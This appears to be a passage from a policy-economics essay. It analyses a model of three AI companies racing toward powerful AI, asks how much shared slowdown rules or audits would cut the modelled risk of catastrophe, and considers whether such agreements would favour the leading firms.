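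Adding up the monthly hazard rates of a catastrophe gives the *cumulative hazard*. Suppose one more month of delay at all three companies would lower it by *V*. A racing company will slow down a little further only if *V* is at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so the company requires about 8.3%.

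The discount rate is multiplied by three because each company's research causes only a third of the danger. A company that slows alone gets a third of the safety benefit but bears all of its own delay. The second term is its loss from giving its rivals a head start. Under a common rule, all the companies slow together and none gains on the others, so they should accept a further month of delay if *V* is at least 0.25%.

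| Arrangement in Gan's model | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to 0.06% | 35% at its rivals | About 20 months at its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

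In the model, a near-halt by one company lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, about 27% of the reduction when the same restraint binds all three companies. A one-year delay by all three lowers it by 28 points, so a modest limit that everyone accepts reduces the risk more than extreme caution by one company.

Even a research share of 0.06% allows research to continue, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months, 0.06% of a company's computing power is more than all it had at the start.

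The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, not from measurements of the real industry. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and chooses κ to produce that result. The model can therefore show only how strong the commercial contest would have to be for companies to race this fast, not that they do. If a head start mattered half as much, the race would take 29 months and the risk would be 49%.

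The benefit of waiting depends on what safety researchers learn in the meantime. Gan set their rate of progress so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project judged that a 40% risk would remain if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan assumed that the same figure applies to a year's pause. If researchers learned nothing about safety over time, nobody in the model would slow down, with or without a common rule. The 69 months are also best only for the companies' own payoffs. Gan leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI, what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, and competition from abroad.

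If the danger is lower, a common rule still reduces the risk, but by less. If the race has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the rule lowers that chance to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Gan concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, because companies that sign it still gain just as much from speed. The accord's audits could still make the race safer. If they led every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would race faster. That is slightly better than if one company nearly stopped development. However, the accord does not require any particular amount of safety research.

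### Who gains from delay?

The race continues while the companies negotiate, and whether a company benefits from that depends partly on its position. Suppose one company is six months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other. Gan's formula gives it a 44% chance of winning the prize. If its lead will grow to a year during the talks, its chance rises to 55%, so it has a reason to delay. If its rivals are catching up, it should want an agreement soon.

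The terms of an agreement also matter. If every company waits the same number of months, the leader keeps its six-month lead and its chance stays at 44%. A ceiling on capability, which no company may exceed until safety catches up, lets the rivals draw level and reduces the leader's chance to 33%. The rivals will therefore hold out for a ceiling, while the leader holds out for equal delays. As in Fearon's account of treaties, each side has more reason to hold out when the agreement is expected to last.

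If the danger is great enough, nobody gains by holding out. With Gan's 75% as a rough estimate of the risk of catastrophe if the race continues, a leader whose advantage would grow to a year has about a 14% chance of both avoiding catastrophe and winning (0.25 × 0.55). Under a common rule that preserves a six-month lead, the chance is about 41% (0.94 × 0.44). But if the race carries only a 25% risk, the chances are about 41% with racing and 42% under the rule, and a leader who dislikes waiting would rather race. Two equally selfish companies can therefore disagree about a slowdown because they disagree about the danger.

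A company that stays out of an agreement to slow development gains the most commercially, because it can keep developing while the others wait. If it also catches up, it becomes another dangerous competitor in the race. Partial agreements are therefore most useful when the companies outside them are too far behind to catch up before the slowdown ends.

### Do such agreements serve the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei proposed to slow the race when his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf calls the race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", but he questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

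An agreement could help Anthropic by preserving its lead, or help all the large companies by making it harder for newcomers to catch up. Slower progress would harm customers, who would have no say in the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock argue for requiring wide consent because it protects the people a decision could harm. A pact that needs only the companies' consent does not give their customers that protection.

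The endorsements are some evidence that the plan doesn't simply favour Anthropic, because OpenAI and Musk would have had good reason to reject a plan that did. This evidence is weak while the plan has no definite terms, and it doesn't show how the plan would affect newcomers, who were not among the four.

An agreement can benefit the leaders and still make everyone safer. Equal delays preserve the leader's advantage, but the leader may not agree to slow down on any other terms. Governments can limit the harm to others by setting the rules themselves, applying them only to the most capable models and adding a sunset clause. Amodei's November outline relies on legislation, which partly answers Karpf's objection, although Anthropic would still have a strong interest in how Congress wrote it. If a leader accepted a ceiling that its rivals could reach, it would give up part of its lead, which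 would make its support for a slowdown much easier to believe.
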